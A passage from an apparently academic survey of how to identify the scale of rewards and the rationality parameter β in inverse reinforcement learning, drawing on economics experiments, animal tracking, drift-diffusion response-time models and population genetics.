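Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration in small grid worlds, where the reward depends on the colours of the squares. Each simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known rewards, and then five times on an unknown one. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a robot. When the simulated people were very noisy, inferences using the calibrated β were much better than those using β = 1, and about as good as those using the true β.

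They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The experimenters used the feedback on four rewards to fit β, then inferred the fifth. Calibration helped with demonstrations, which the experiment deliberately made difficult with slipping controls. It made little difference to comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to collect.

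This is evidence that β can carry over from one goal to another when the interface stays the same. The difference the study found between demonstrations and comparisons suggests that β need not carry over from one kind of feedback to another. The study does not show that the method found the right unit, because Ghosal and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how well a robot would do if it acted on it, and multiplying the whole reward by a constant would not change what the robot does. The participants were also pursuing goals they had been given, and may be more or less careful with their own.

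Simulated people with systematic biases are a harder test of calibration. When they undervalued the future, the fitted β was nearly the same for every reward. When they overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes, β varied much more between rewards, and calibration did no better than setting β = 1. Even a stable β was not enough when people were extremely short-sighted. The Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour well, but so many rewards explained it about equally well that calibration could not find the right one.

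Abels and colleagues applied all the parameters fitted to one social dilemma, both the weights and β, to another, and they kept some predictive value. Parameters fitted to 15 preference tests (ten established and five new) did worse, and consistently underestimated how much money the language models would earn for themselves in the dilemmas. A change in the weights, rather than in β, may explain this, because the models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally in the tests but gave the partner's almost no weight in the dilemmas.

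### Money as a known reward

Economists have long paid people to play games, and these games can serve as a calibration task. When payoffs are in money, β has units of one over money, and an experimenter can estimate it directly. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that a β of 1.05 best fits the two-player games that Selten and Chmura studied in 2008, and uses the QRE with this β to estimate a payoff that the analyst does not know.

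For example, suppose a player chooses between an option that always pays 4 and one that pays an unknown amount x if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise. If the opponent goes left half the time and the player takes the risky option 73% of the time, the log-odds of the risky choice are about 1. With β = 1.05, this gives 1 = 1.05(0.5x − 4), so x is about 9.9. If β were a tenth as large, x would be about 27, and if it were ten times as large, x would be about 8.2.

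Errors of this size are possible, because *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports estimates of β that differ by an order of magnitude between games. It attributes the differences to some strategies being more salient than others, and its estimates become consistent once the model includes salience. β may therefore carry over between games better than the raw estimates suggest, but only if the model also includes whatever else influences the choice.

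A more direct test is to change the stakes and leave everything else alone. If β per pound is constant, multiplying all the payoffs by four should have the same effect as multiplying β by four. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) found little support for the predicted changes in behaviour. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) analyses an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which a correct guess raised the chance of a prize by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. Participants responded less to the reward than the standard model of costly information predicts. When the answers are equally likely, that model reduces to Boltzmann choice, so it predicts that someone who is right 60% of the time for 5 points will be right 99.95% of the time for 95.

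Differences between people can explain part of this. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experiments fit a single parameter to a whole pool of participants. Suppose half have a β of 0.2 and half a β of 5. When the options differ by 1, the pool picks the better one 77% of the time, which implies a β of 1.22. When they differ by 4, it does so 84% of the time, which implies a β of 0.42. The fitted β falls by almost two-thirds, although each person's β is the same, because the consistent half already picked the better option almost every time. An observer who calibrates β on a group at low stakes and uses it at high stakes would therefore underestimate the reward differences. The model fit the 2000 experiments significantly better once it allowed for differences between people.

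Payments still help to set the scale. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) estimates how much players value an item from how they play allocation games. When the games had no payments, the estimates from its best model did not reach the correct scale, especially for low-value items. Even with payments, the unit depends on the assumption that reward is proportional to money.

### Population size from neutral diversity

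For binding sites, the counterpart of calibrating β is to estimate ν from other DNA in the same species, using variants whose fitness difference is known to be zero. This neutral DNA is informative because mutation adds variation at a rate that biologists can measure, and drift removes it faster in small populations. In contrast, two options with equal rewards cannot be used to calibrate β, because a Boltzmann agent picks each half the time whatever β is.

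Platt, Weber and Liberles (2018), in *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters*, give the neutral diversity in the simplest model as 2Nu, where u is the mutation rate. Neutral diversity is roughly the fraction of letters at which two randomly chosen copies differ. If they differ at 0.8% of letters and u is two per billion, N is two million. Then ν is about 2N, or four million, and a scaled selection strength S of 20 means that losing the site reduces fitness by five parts in a million.

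The same calculation can be done for yeast, using the effective population size of about ten million that Haldane and colleagues cite. The S of 18.2 for REB1 then implies that losing one site lowers fitness by 0.9 parts in a million. The fitted f₀ of 0.999 would imply a reduction of one part in a thousand, about 1,100 times as much. The two estimates do not conflict, because the binding sites determined S for this factor but not f₀.

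Calibration has the same weakness here as with choices. Platt and colleagues stress that outside the simplest model, different observations of one population can correspond to different effective sizes. Variants with large effects spread or disappear quickly and so reflect recent conditions, whereas neutral variants reflect a longer history. Selection on neighbouring DNA also increases drift locally, and a population divided into groups may have no single effective size. An N estimated from neutral diversity is therefore right for binding sites only if drift has acted on them much as it has on neutral variants.

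### What happens when β is wrong

If data were unlimited, a wrong β would only rescale the reward. With few observations, it also changes how strongly each choice counts as evidence. Suppose an observer knows that A and B differ by 1 in reward but not which is better, and sees the agent choose B once. Starting from even odds, an observer who assumes β = 0.5 becomes 62% sure that B is better, while one who assumes β = 5 becomes 99.3% sure. If the true β is 0.5, the agent picks the worse option 38% of the time, and the second observer is then 99.3% sure of the wrong answer.

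This is why overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. They also argue that underestimating β is harmless if the person is perfectly rational, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood for any assumed β. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. When the denominator is included, doubling the true reward makes perfect choices even more probable, so the true reward is not generally the most likely one. The case for choosing a low β when unsure therefore rests on the simulations and the danger of overconfidence.

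In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested how sensitive QVIRL is to the assumed value of β. They chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in grid worlds, and trained the method on every combination of true and assumed value, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They then compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more demonstrations, the results depended more on how well the assumed value matched the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate.

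Jeon and colleagues found something similar for a second-level parameter, which governs how rationally a person chooses what kind of feedback to give. When they varied the assumed parameter from 0 to 10 and averaged over 50 random rewards, the true value did not always lead to the best decisions. A β that works well for a learner with limited data may therefore be a poor estimate of the person's rationality.

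A wrong β matters more when the observer combines evidence of different quality. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. If a demonstration favours B and a comparison favours A by the same amount of reward, the comparison should count 100 times as much, but an observer who sets β to 1 for both would weight them equally. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a separate β for each comparison, based on how reliable the feedback is likely to be. This can correct the relative weights of the comparisons, but someone still has to choose the overall level of β.

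## Comparing agents and environments

Calibration requires a task whose reward the observer already knows. Without one, the observer may still be able to compare several agents, or one agent in several environments. Comparing behaviour across environments or discount factors can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Comparing agents with the same reward but different temperatures gives the ratio of their temperatures, but neither comparison determines the overall scale of the reward.

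### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose two MCE agents have the same reward and the same known temperature λ, but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Each policy on its own fits many rewards, one for each soft value function v. Since the agents share a reward, however, every state and action must satisfy

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'|s,a)\, v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'|s,a)\, v_2(s')$$

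With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy, so the solution cannot be unique. At best, the equations determine the reward up to an additive constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that this happens when the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂, satisfy w₁(s) − γ₁Σp₁w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂Σp₂w₂(s′) for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this in terms of shaping, where the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

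This condition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. Let Tₐ be the n × n matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with a superscript for the environment. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

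where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. If the agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, it is enough to stack the differences between the first action's matrix and each of the others, and check that the result has rank n − 1.

The animal with two feeding patches passes this simpler test. One path leads to patch 1 from either patch and the other leads to patch 2, so the difference between the matrices is

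$$T_1 - T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 1, or n − 1. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the animal headed for patch 1 90% of the time. This could mean that it liked the path, that it liked the food in patch 1, or that it liked patch 1 even more but disliked the path there. Now suppose the observer finds a more patient animal with the same reward and temperature, and γ = 0.8. If the reward is for the path, this animal also heads for patch 1 90% of the time. If the reward is for the food, the figure is 97%, and under the third account it is 99.4%.

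The test fails if the tide carries the animal to its next patch whichever path it takes. The two matrices are then equal, so their difference has rank 0. The animal may strongly prefer patch 1, but we cannot infer this from its choices because they don't affect whether it gets there. The tide is an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, observing any number of agents is not enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant.

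A reward that is not fully identified may still be enough for prediction. Rolland and colleagues study a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the rank would have to be 799 to identify the reward, but for two firms facing different amounts of randomness it is only 552. Even so, every reward that fits both firms correctly predicts what a third firm would do when productivity is much more volatile. The general condition for such predictions is that observing the third agent would not narrow down the reward further.

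Restricting the reward can also make it identifiable. If the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the behaviour of the same two firms determines the weights exactly, with no additive constant left over. But this result, like the others, assumes that λ is known.

Passing the rank test does not guarantee a good estimate from limited data. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations can be close to having extra solutions, and then small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward. In the feeding example, about 70 choices by an animal with γ = 0.8 would separate the food account from the path account by two standard errors. If γ were 0.51, the accounts would predict 90.4% and 90%, and separating them would take about 24,000 choices.

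The observer also has to know that the temperature is the same in both cases. Otherwise, the patient animal's 97% could arise because it likes the path and has a β 1.6 times as large, with no interest in the food. A perfectly rational agent has no temperature, but without one, its behaviour can't fix the scale of the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a few to learn all that such an agent's behaviour can reveal. Cao and colleagues note that this still leaves the scale and an additive constant undetermined.

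### Ratios of temperatures

Suppose two agents face the same choice and share the same reward, but may differ in β. One picks A over B 88% of the time and the other 62% of the time, so their log-odds are about 2.0 and 0.5. Each log-odds value equals that agent's β times the reward difference between A and B. Dividing the first value by the second cancels the reward difference and shows that the first agent's β is about four times the second's.

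Adding more agents does not reveal the common scale, so the values could be 4 and 1 or 0.4 and 0.1. In sequential problems, potential shaping also remains undetermined. It leaves the policy unchanged at every β, so observing more agents in the same environment reveals nothing more about it, even if their temperatures differ.

The observer can partly test whether the agents share a reward. If they do, the first agent's log-odds should be four times the second's for every pair of options. Log-odds of 1.2 and 0.3 between B and C would fit, while 1.2 and 0.9 would rule out a shared reward under the Boltzmann model. In general, m agents choosing among n options provide m(n − 1) independent log-odds, and the model has n + m − 2 quantities to fit once the scale is set. This leaves (m − 1)(n − 2) checks, which is zero when there are only two options.

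However, these checks show only that the agents' rewards are proportional. The second agent might be just as consistent as the first but care a quarter as much about everything, so the ratio of four is a ratio of rationality parameters only if the agents care equally.

In sequential problems, the calculation also depends on how the agents plan. Boltzmann-rational agents with the same reward have the same Q\* whatever their β, so the observer can still divide their log-odds to find the ratio of their β values. MCE agents also value having options, and how much this matters relative to reward depends on temperature. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 that ends the episode and a reward of 0.5 that leads to ten worthless actions, with γ = 0.9, an agent with β = 1 has log-odds of −1.57 for the first action, and one with β = 8 has log-odds of 1.93. Dividing these would give a negative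 ratio. The bonus for the ten actions lowers the log-odds by 0.9 log 10, or 2.07, at any β. Adding this back gives log-odds of 0.5 and 4.0, whose ratio is the correct 8.

### Agents with different biases

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) relaxes the assumption of a shared reward. Its method, IRLEED, uses demonstrations from several people, each labelled with the person who produced it. Person i has a rationality parameter βᵢ and acts on the reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward that everyone is trying to pursue and εᵢ is a personal bias. IRLEED estimates θ and every εᵢ and βᵢ together.

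Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so once biases are allowed, the data no longer determine even the ratio of the agents' β's. Suppose two drivers care about speed and safety, with products (4, 2) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. The first driver could be unbiased, with θ = (2, 1) and β = 2. The second could then have β = 1 and undervalue speed by 1, or have β = 0.5 and overvalue safety by 1. The ratio of their β's is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

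Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is only one of many that maximise the likelihood, and they give no guarantee of recovering it. Even θ = 0 is compatible with the likelihood, with the biases explaining all the behaviour. They penalise large biases to discourage this. But the penalty cannot set a sensible scale, because halving θ and every bias while doubling every β leaves the fit unchanged and reduces the penalty.

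IRLEED can still be useful for imitation. In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, it performed 30.3% better on average than maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all the demonstrations as coming from one expert. In one example, standard IRL overvalued a corner that biased demonstrators visited too often, and IRLEED corrected the mistake. In the more complex environments, Beliaev and Pedarsani assessed only how well the learned policies performed, so those results do not show whether the method separated β from bias.

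Another approach does not use β. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. They prove that maximum-entropy methods with a separate β for each demonstrator can have a persistent error in cases where their own method's error is arbitrarily small. A shortfall of 0.1 has no meaning until the reward has a scale, so they require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1. Whoever supplies the limits has to use the same scale.

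### Sorting unlabelled trajectories

Sometimes the observer does not know which agents share a reward. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) handles this case by sorting trajectories into K reward classes and H temperature levels at the same time. Any reward class can occur with any temperature level, so there are KH groups. IRLEED allows each person a separate bias and β. TRAIL-IRL does not require knowing who produced each trajectory, but it assumes that a few rewards and temperatures account for everyone.

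To get a unique answer, the method centres the rewards so that their weighted average over the actions in each state is zero, which rules out potential shaping. It also requires the weighted mean of the squared rewards to be 1, which sets the scale. Zhu and colleagues prove that every policy, except the one that is uniformly random in every state, corresponds to exactly one such reward and one temperature.

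About 90% of the time, the animal heads for patch 1. With equal weights and λ = 1, the centred rewards are 1.10 for the path to patch 1 and −1.10 for the other path. Dividing by 1.10 gives rewards of 1 and −1, with a temperature of 0.91. The result is the same whether the animal likes the path or the food, so it is a convenient description of the behaviour that doesn't identify the motive.

Their main theorem concerns the mixture. It assumes that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, that every state is reachable from every other, and that all KH groups contain some trajectories. The distribution of trajectories then determines the rewards, the temperatures, the size of each group, and K and H themselves, apart from the order of the labels. A sufficient length for each trajectory is

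$$T \geq 2KH|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

steps, where |𝒮| is the number of states. With two rewards, two temperatures and 80 states, this is 639 steps.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated trajectories in a grid of that size. Longer trajectories improved both the estimated rewards and the sorting. With only ten steps per trajectory, adding more trajectories improved the rewards but hardly helped the sorting, because ten steps reveal little about any one individual. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the method found the correct K and H in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting. It also predicted new trajectories better than a model with the same number of groups and a single temperature. With two rewards and two temperatures, it typically gave a new 1,000-step trajectory about nine times the probability that the single-temperature model did.

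A corollary of the theorem is that the single-temperature model cannot reproduce the crossed one when H is at least 2. This is true only because the paper assumes that every reward has the same norm. If rewards could differ in norm, a single-temperature model could give each group its own multiple of the relevant reward and match the crossed model exactly. The simulations cannot test this assumption because their data were generated from rewards of norm 1.

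### White storks

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of 79 white storks on their autumn migration. Each of the 140 trajectories covers one bird from August to October of one year. The team divided the map into 7,893 cells, 20 km across, and described each day's movement as one of eight directions or a stay.

They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily than the AIC does here, to compare models with up to five reward classes and four temperature levels. The model with four reward classes and three temperatures scored best. Three reward classes scored only 1.75 points worse, so the evidence for a fourth is weak. The best single-temperature model scored 179 points worse. The table shows the most probable group for each trajectory.

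| Reward class | λ = 0.544 | λ = 0.801 | λ = 1.048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: southwest, direct | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| 2: southwest, with more stops | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| 3: staying in the north | 7 | 44 | 15 |
| 4: further south | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The theorem does not guarantee that these groups are identifiable. For 12 groups, the track length it gives as sufficient is 189,431 steps, while the average track has about 74. Shorter tracks might still be enough, especially because the rewards depend on only five features. But the theorem also requires every group to have members, and three of the groups are practically empty.

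The 179-point gap is strong evidence that birds with similar relative preferences differ in how decisively they act on them, but it does not show whether the less decisive birds are less consistent or care less. Comparisons between reward classes are even more doubtful. Birds in class 2 mostly have the highest temperature and those in class 1 the lowest, but choosing different weights for the norm could change the rewards' relative sizes, and therefore the temperatures. Within a class, if the birds share a reward of the same size, the highest temperature is 1.9 times the lowest whichever norm the observer uses.

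Birds with higher temperatures took less direct routes and tended to fly further ahead of other birds in their class. On a scale from 0 at the back to 1 at the front, the difference between the lowest and highest temperatures corresponds to about 0.25. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier studies in which leading storks searched for rising air and followers used their movements as a guide. If the same happened here, some of what the model treats as randomness may be a purposeful search for rising air, which its description of the environment leaves out.

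### Population sizes across lineages

Geneticists can compare species the way an observer compares agents. In *Inferring Long-Term Effective Population Size with Mutation–Selection Models*, Latrille, Lanore and Lartillot (2021) model protein-coding genes by giving each of the 20 amino acids a log fitness at each site in the protein. These fitness profiles are the same in all lineages and correspond to the shared reward. Effective population size N varies between lineages, as β varies between agents.

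If we treat DNA changes that leave the protein the same as neutral, their rate gives the mutation rate. As at binding sites, a change that alters an amino acid becomes established at x/(1 − e⁻ˣ) times the neutral rate, where x is 4N times the change in log fitness, f. If x is −1 for a harmful change in one lineage, the change becomes established at 58% of the neutral rate. In a lineage with twice the population size, x is −2 and the rate is 31%. An observer who sees both rates can infer that N has doubled, as long as the change is equally harmful in both lineages. At a single site, the change might have become twice as harmful instead, but if x doubles at many unrelated sites, a larger population is the simpler explanation.

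Since N and f occur only as a product, Latrille and colleagues set N to 1 at the root of the evolutionary tree and measure all other population sizes relative to this ancestor. A value of 2 means twice the ancestral size, whatever that was. Platt and colleagues suggest that population size and selection may become identifiable when one varies across lineages and the other across sites, but this can hold only up to their common scale.

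Latrille and colleagues checked their estimates by simulating evolution with known population sizes. When each site had its own fixed fitness profile, the estimates followed the true values closely (r² = 0.92). They remained close when the simulation included linkage between sites and short-term changes in population size, which the method ignores. The results were worse when a mutation's effect depended on the rest of the protein. In one such simulation, the method recovered the trends but underestimated the range of population sizes. In another, where fitness depended on how stably the protein folds, the estimates were almost unrelated to the true values (r² = 0.01).

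The stability model breaks the assumption of shared profiles in an especially damaging way. Smaller populations evolve less stable proteins, for which a further loss of stability does more harm. This offsets the effect of the smaller population, so x hardly changes. An observer of choices would have the same problem if noisier agents tended to have more at stake, since their log-odds could match those of more consistent agents.

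Results for real species were mixed. Among 77 placental mammals, estimated population size was lower in species that are heavier, live longer and mature later, as biologists would expect. Estimates were also lower for isopods that live underground than for those on the surface. In primates, however, the estimates showed no significant correlation with body size, lifespan or neutral diversity. The range was also too narrow, since the largest estimate among the mammals was only about nine times the smallest, while independent estimates differ tenfold between humans and mice alone. Latrille and colleagues suspect that interactions between sites are the cause, so the direction of a difference in population size is more reliable than its magnitude.

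If the ratios are right, one absolute value is enough to set the scale for the whole tree. Neutral diversity in a living species could supply that value, though the same caution applies as for binding sites. Similarly, an observer who has calibrated one agent on a known reward does not need to calibrate the others. If that agent's β is 2 and another agent with the same reward has log-odds a quarter as large, the second agent's β is 0.5.

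## Using response times and changes over time

Suppose two people each pick A over B 88% of the time, but one usually answers in a second and the other takes four. They probably differ in how strongly they prefer A or in how carefully they decide, and their response times can help separate the two. Similarly, the speed at which a gene variant spreads provides information that the evolutionary steady state lacks.

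### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often relate choices to response times with the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. A person choosing between A and B accumulates evidence, and the total after t seconds is

$$E(t) = vt + W(t)$$

The drift rate v is positive if the person prefers A, and W(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance t. The person picks A when the total reaches a threshold a, and B when it reaches −a (so a is a level of evidence here, not an action). A stronger preference means a faster drift, and a more cautious person has a higher threshold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the log-odds and the mean decision time:

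$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2av, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann model for two options. If the drift equals the reward difference, β is 2a. Choices determine only the product av, but the mean time also depends on the ratio a/v.

A person who picks A 88% of the time has log-odds of 2, so the threshold a times the drift v is 1, and tanh(av) is 0.76. If their mean decision time is 1 second, a/v is 1.31, so v ≈ 0.87 and a ≈ 1.15. If it is 4 seconds, a/v is 5.25, so v ≈ 0.44 and a ≈ 2.29. The slower person has half the drift and twice the threshold.

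### Value in units of noise

This calculation assumed that the variance of the noise grows by 1 per second. If the noise's standard deviation is σ times as large, the log-odds are 2av/σ² and the mean time is (a/v)tanh(av/σ²). Multiplying v, a and σ by the same number changes neither the log-odds nor the mean time, so the observer can learn only the ratios v/σ and a/σ. If the slower person's evidence is twice as noisy as the faster person's, both people have a drift of 0.87 and the slower person's threshold is 4.58.

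Donkin, Brown and Heathcote (2009), in *The overconstraint of response time models*, point out that researchers have to fix one parameter arbitrarily in every model of this family. In the drift-diffusion model, they usually fix the noise. Donkin and colleagues object that researchers fix it in every experimental condition, when fixing it in one would be enough, and so assume without testing that the noise is the same in all of them. Donkin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on detecting stimuli at five levels of contrast, and found that relaxing this assumption could improve the fit by enough to justify the extra parameters.

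Noise may also differ between people. Nunez, Schubert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive models of decision-making with identifiable parameters* that such differences help explain differences in cognitive ability. Behaviour alone cannot separate a person's drift, caution and noise, but the paper's simulations show that brain recordings can help if the researcher knows which parameter the recordings relate to.

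*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes a model that connects drift to reward with the further assumption that drift is a constant k times the difference in expected reward. With the noise set to 1, β = 2ak. Response times separate a from the drift, but not k from the reward difference, because someone who cares twice as much about the outcome has the same drift as someone who perceives the difference twice as clearly.

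Some methods for learning from human comparisons fix the threshold as well as the noise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the thresholds at ±½, which makes β equal to 1. The choice formula in Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), *Preference Learning with Response Time*, makes β equal to 2. In both cases response times can improve the estimates, but the scale comes from the assumed threshold.

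### Recovering preferences from response times

Response times can be useful even without the drift-diffusion model. Suppose that A's momentary appeal exceeds B's by 1 on 60% of occasions and falls short by 2 on the other 40%. The person usually picks A, although B is better on average by 0.2. Choices alone would mislead an observer who didn't know how the noise was distributed. But if larger momentary differences lead to faster decisions, the person will choose B more quickly than A, which is a sign that A may not be better on average.

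Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, turn this idea into a condition on response times. When the condition holds, choices reveal the better option whatever the distribution of the noise. In effect, the person must have chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline. In the example, the person has chosen only B by an early deadline, so the condition fails. The 2018 version of *Time Will Tell* proves that standard drift-diffusion models always satisfy the condition. The result can be used to infer which option is better, but not by how much.

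Response times help most in measuring the strength of a preference when a person almost always picks the same option. With a threshold of 1, a person with a drift of 2 picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and one with a drift of 3 picks it 99.8% of the time. Fifty choices would hardly distinguish the two, but their mean decision times, 0.48 and 0.33 seconds, differ by almost a third.

Li and colleagues exploited this by coding the two choices as +1 and −1 and dividing the average choice by the average time, which gives v/a. They used this ratio to search for a person's favourite option within a limited total time. In simulations based on three datasets of human decisions, using the ratio led to fewer mistakes than using choices alone. However, the simulated people followed drift-diffusion models fitted to the real people's decisions, so the comparison shows how much response times help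 when the model is right.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum now and ten dollars later. It fitted a model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The average error rate was 6.27% with response times and 7.54% without. Including response times also made nearly 90% of the participants look more patient. The paper separates drift (v) from threshold (a) by combining v/a, which comes from choices and times together, with av, which comes from choices alone.

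Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study pooled data from anonymous people. If 70% prefer A with a drift of 0.5, 30% prefer B with a drift of 2, and everyone's threshold is 1, A wins 52% of the choices although the average preference favours B. They prove that response times make the average preference identifiable, provided that everyone has the same unknown threshold, which they note is equivalent to assuming a common temperature.

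They tested the method on 5,000 choices from the same experiment. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each participant. The cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction, was about 0.998 with response times and at most 0.994 without them. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so the test doesn't measure whether the method recovered the scale.

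### Non-decision time and varying caution

People also need time to read the question and press a button. If this takes 0.3 seconds, the person with a mean response time of 1 second spends 0.7 seconds deciding, and their drift is 1.04 instead of 0.87. For the person who takes 4 seconds, the drift rises only from 0.44 to 0.45. The ratio between the two drifts therefore rises from 2 to 2.3.

Li and colleagues found that ignoring non-decision time made little difference to their search for the best option, but that task depends only on how options rank. Some evidence suggests that non-decision time matters more for the scale. In the 2025 study, only 5% of response times were more than one standard deviation from the model's predicted mean, whereas at least a sixth would have been if the times had followed the model. Non-decision time is a likely reason. The study chose the threshold to match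 the average response time, so a constant delay would raise the threshold and the predicted spread without making the actual times more variable.

The 2026 method is especially sensitive to such delays because it estimates the common threshold from the fastest responses, which the drift has little time to affect. With 5,000 observations and the paper's simulation settings, where the true threshold was 1.25, an uncorrected delay of 0.3 seconds would add about 3.2 to the estimate. An appendix discusses how to adjust for the delay.

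Caution can also vary from one decision to the next. Suppose someone has a drift of 1, with a threshold of 0.5 on half of their decisions and 2 on the other half. They pick the better option 86% of the time and take 1.08 seconds on average. An observer who assumes a single threshold would infer a drift of 0.77. Attention varies too, and Li and colleagues warn that this could make response times from crowdsourced workers unreliable.

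### Allele frequencies over time

In genetics, observers can often watch a population change over time, not just see where it ends up. An allele is a version of a gene, and its frequency x is the fraction of the population's copies of that gene that are this version. Let s be the allele's advantage in log fitness, which has a definite meaning per generation. In the Wright–Fisher model, selection changes x by about s·x(1 − x) per generation on average, and the finite population size N adds random variation with variance of about x(1 − x)/N.

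The table compares two populations that both have an Ns of 10. The steady state depends only on this product, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

| Starting from a frequency of 50% | s = 0.01, N = 1,000 | s = 0.1, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in one generation | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard deviation of that change | 1.6 points | 5 points |
| Generations to reach 90% without drift | 220 | 22 |

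Over ten generations, the larger population has an expected change of about 2.5 points with a standard deviation of about 5, much like the smaller population over one generation. The two trajectories differ mainly in speed, so a biologist who misjudged the generation time tenfold would confuse them. If the generation time is known, s and N can both be identified. Unlike the drift-diffusion model, this model has no unknown unit of noise, because frequencies can be observed directly and the model fixes how much they fluctuate for a given N.

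*Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model* (Guerrero Montero and Blythe, 2023) estimates s and N together by finding the pair that makes the observed frequencies most probable. The exact probabilities are too slow to compute for large populations, so the paper approximates them with a smooth curve for intermediate frequencies and separate probabilities that the allele has disappeared or taken over. It updates this approximation step by step.

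To save computing time, the method can also treat several generations as one, multiplying s by the number of generations and dividing N by it. Guerrero Montero and Blythe tested this shortcut on simulated populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 with s = 0.05, using 2,000 series. The average error in the estimates was around 10% or less.

They also analysed three mutations from an experiment in which yeast populations evolved for 1,000 generations.

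| Gene | s | N | N if selection is ignored | p-value for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE11 | 0.010 | 1,860 | 1,350 | 0.084 |
| IRA1 | 0.0091 | 1,970 | 1,240 | 0.006 |
| IRA2 | 0.019 | 1,980 | 987 | below 0.001 |

The three estimates of N agree well, although each comes from a different population. Ignoring selection lowers them by 27% to 50%, because the model then treats the allele's steady rise as drift. An older approximation gave rather different results for the same data, including an N of 794 for IRA2 and an s of 0.015 for IRA1, so the agreement depends partly on the method.

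A single allele provides limited evidence about N. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* estimates N from all the sites in the genome and then s at each one, much as an observer might estimate a temperature that several agents share. But *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series Using Various Parametric Approximations* warns that including sites under selection makes the estimate of N too low. *The Limits to Estimating Population-Genetic Parameters with Temporal Data* (Lynch and Ho, 2020) instead estimates N from sites whose fluctuations pass a test of neutrality.

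Biologists also have to allow for sampling error, which *Selection Estimation from Genetic Time-Series Data* identifies as a confounder alongside drift. If they sequence only 100 copies from a population of 1,000, sampling adds ten times as much variance as one generation of drift. Drift accumulates over generations but sampling error does not, so a longer series helps separate them.

Selection may also change over time, as caution does in human choices. Guerrero Montero and Blythe applied their method to a 1911 Spanish spelling reform that removed the accents from several one-letter words. It detected changes in selection in 1910 and 1920, with strong selection against the old spellings between those years (s = −0.45, compared with −0.002 before 1910). When they assumed a constant s, they found no significant selection.

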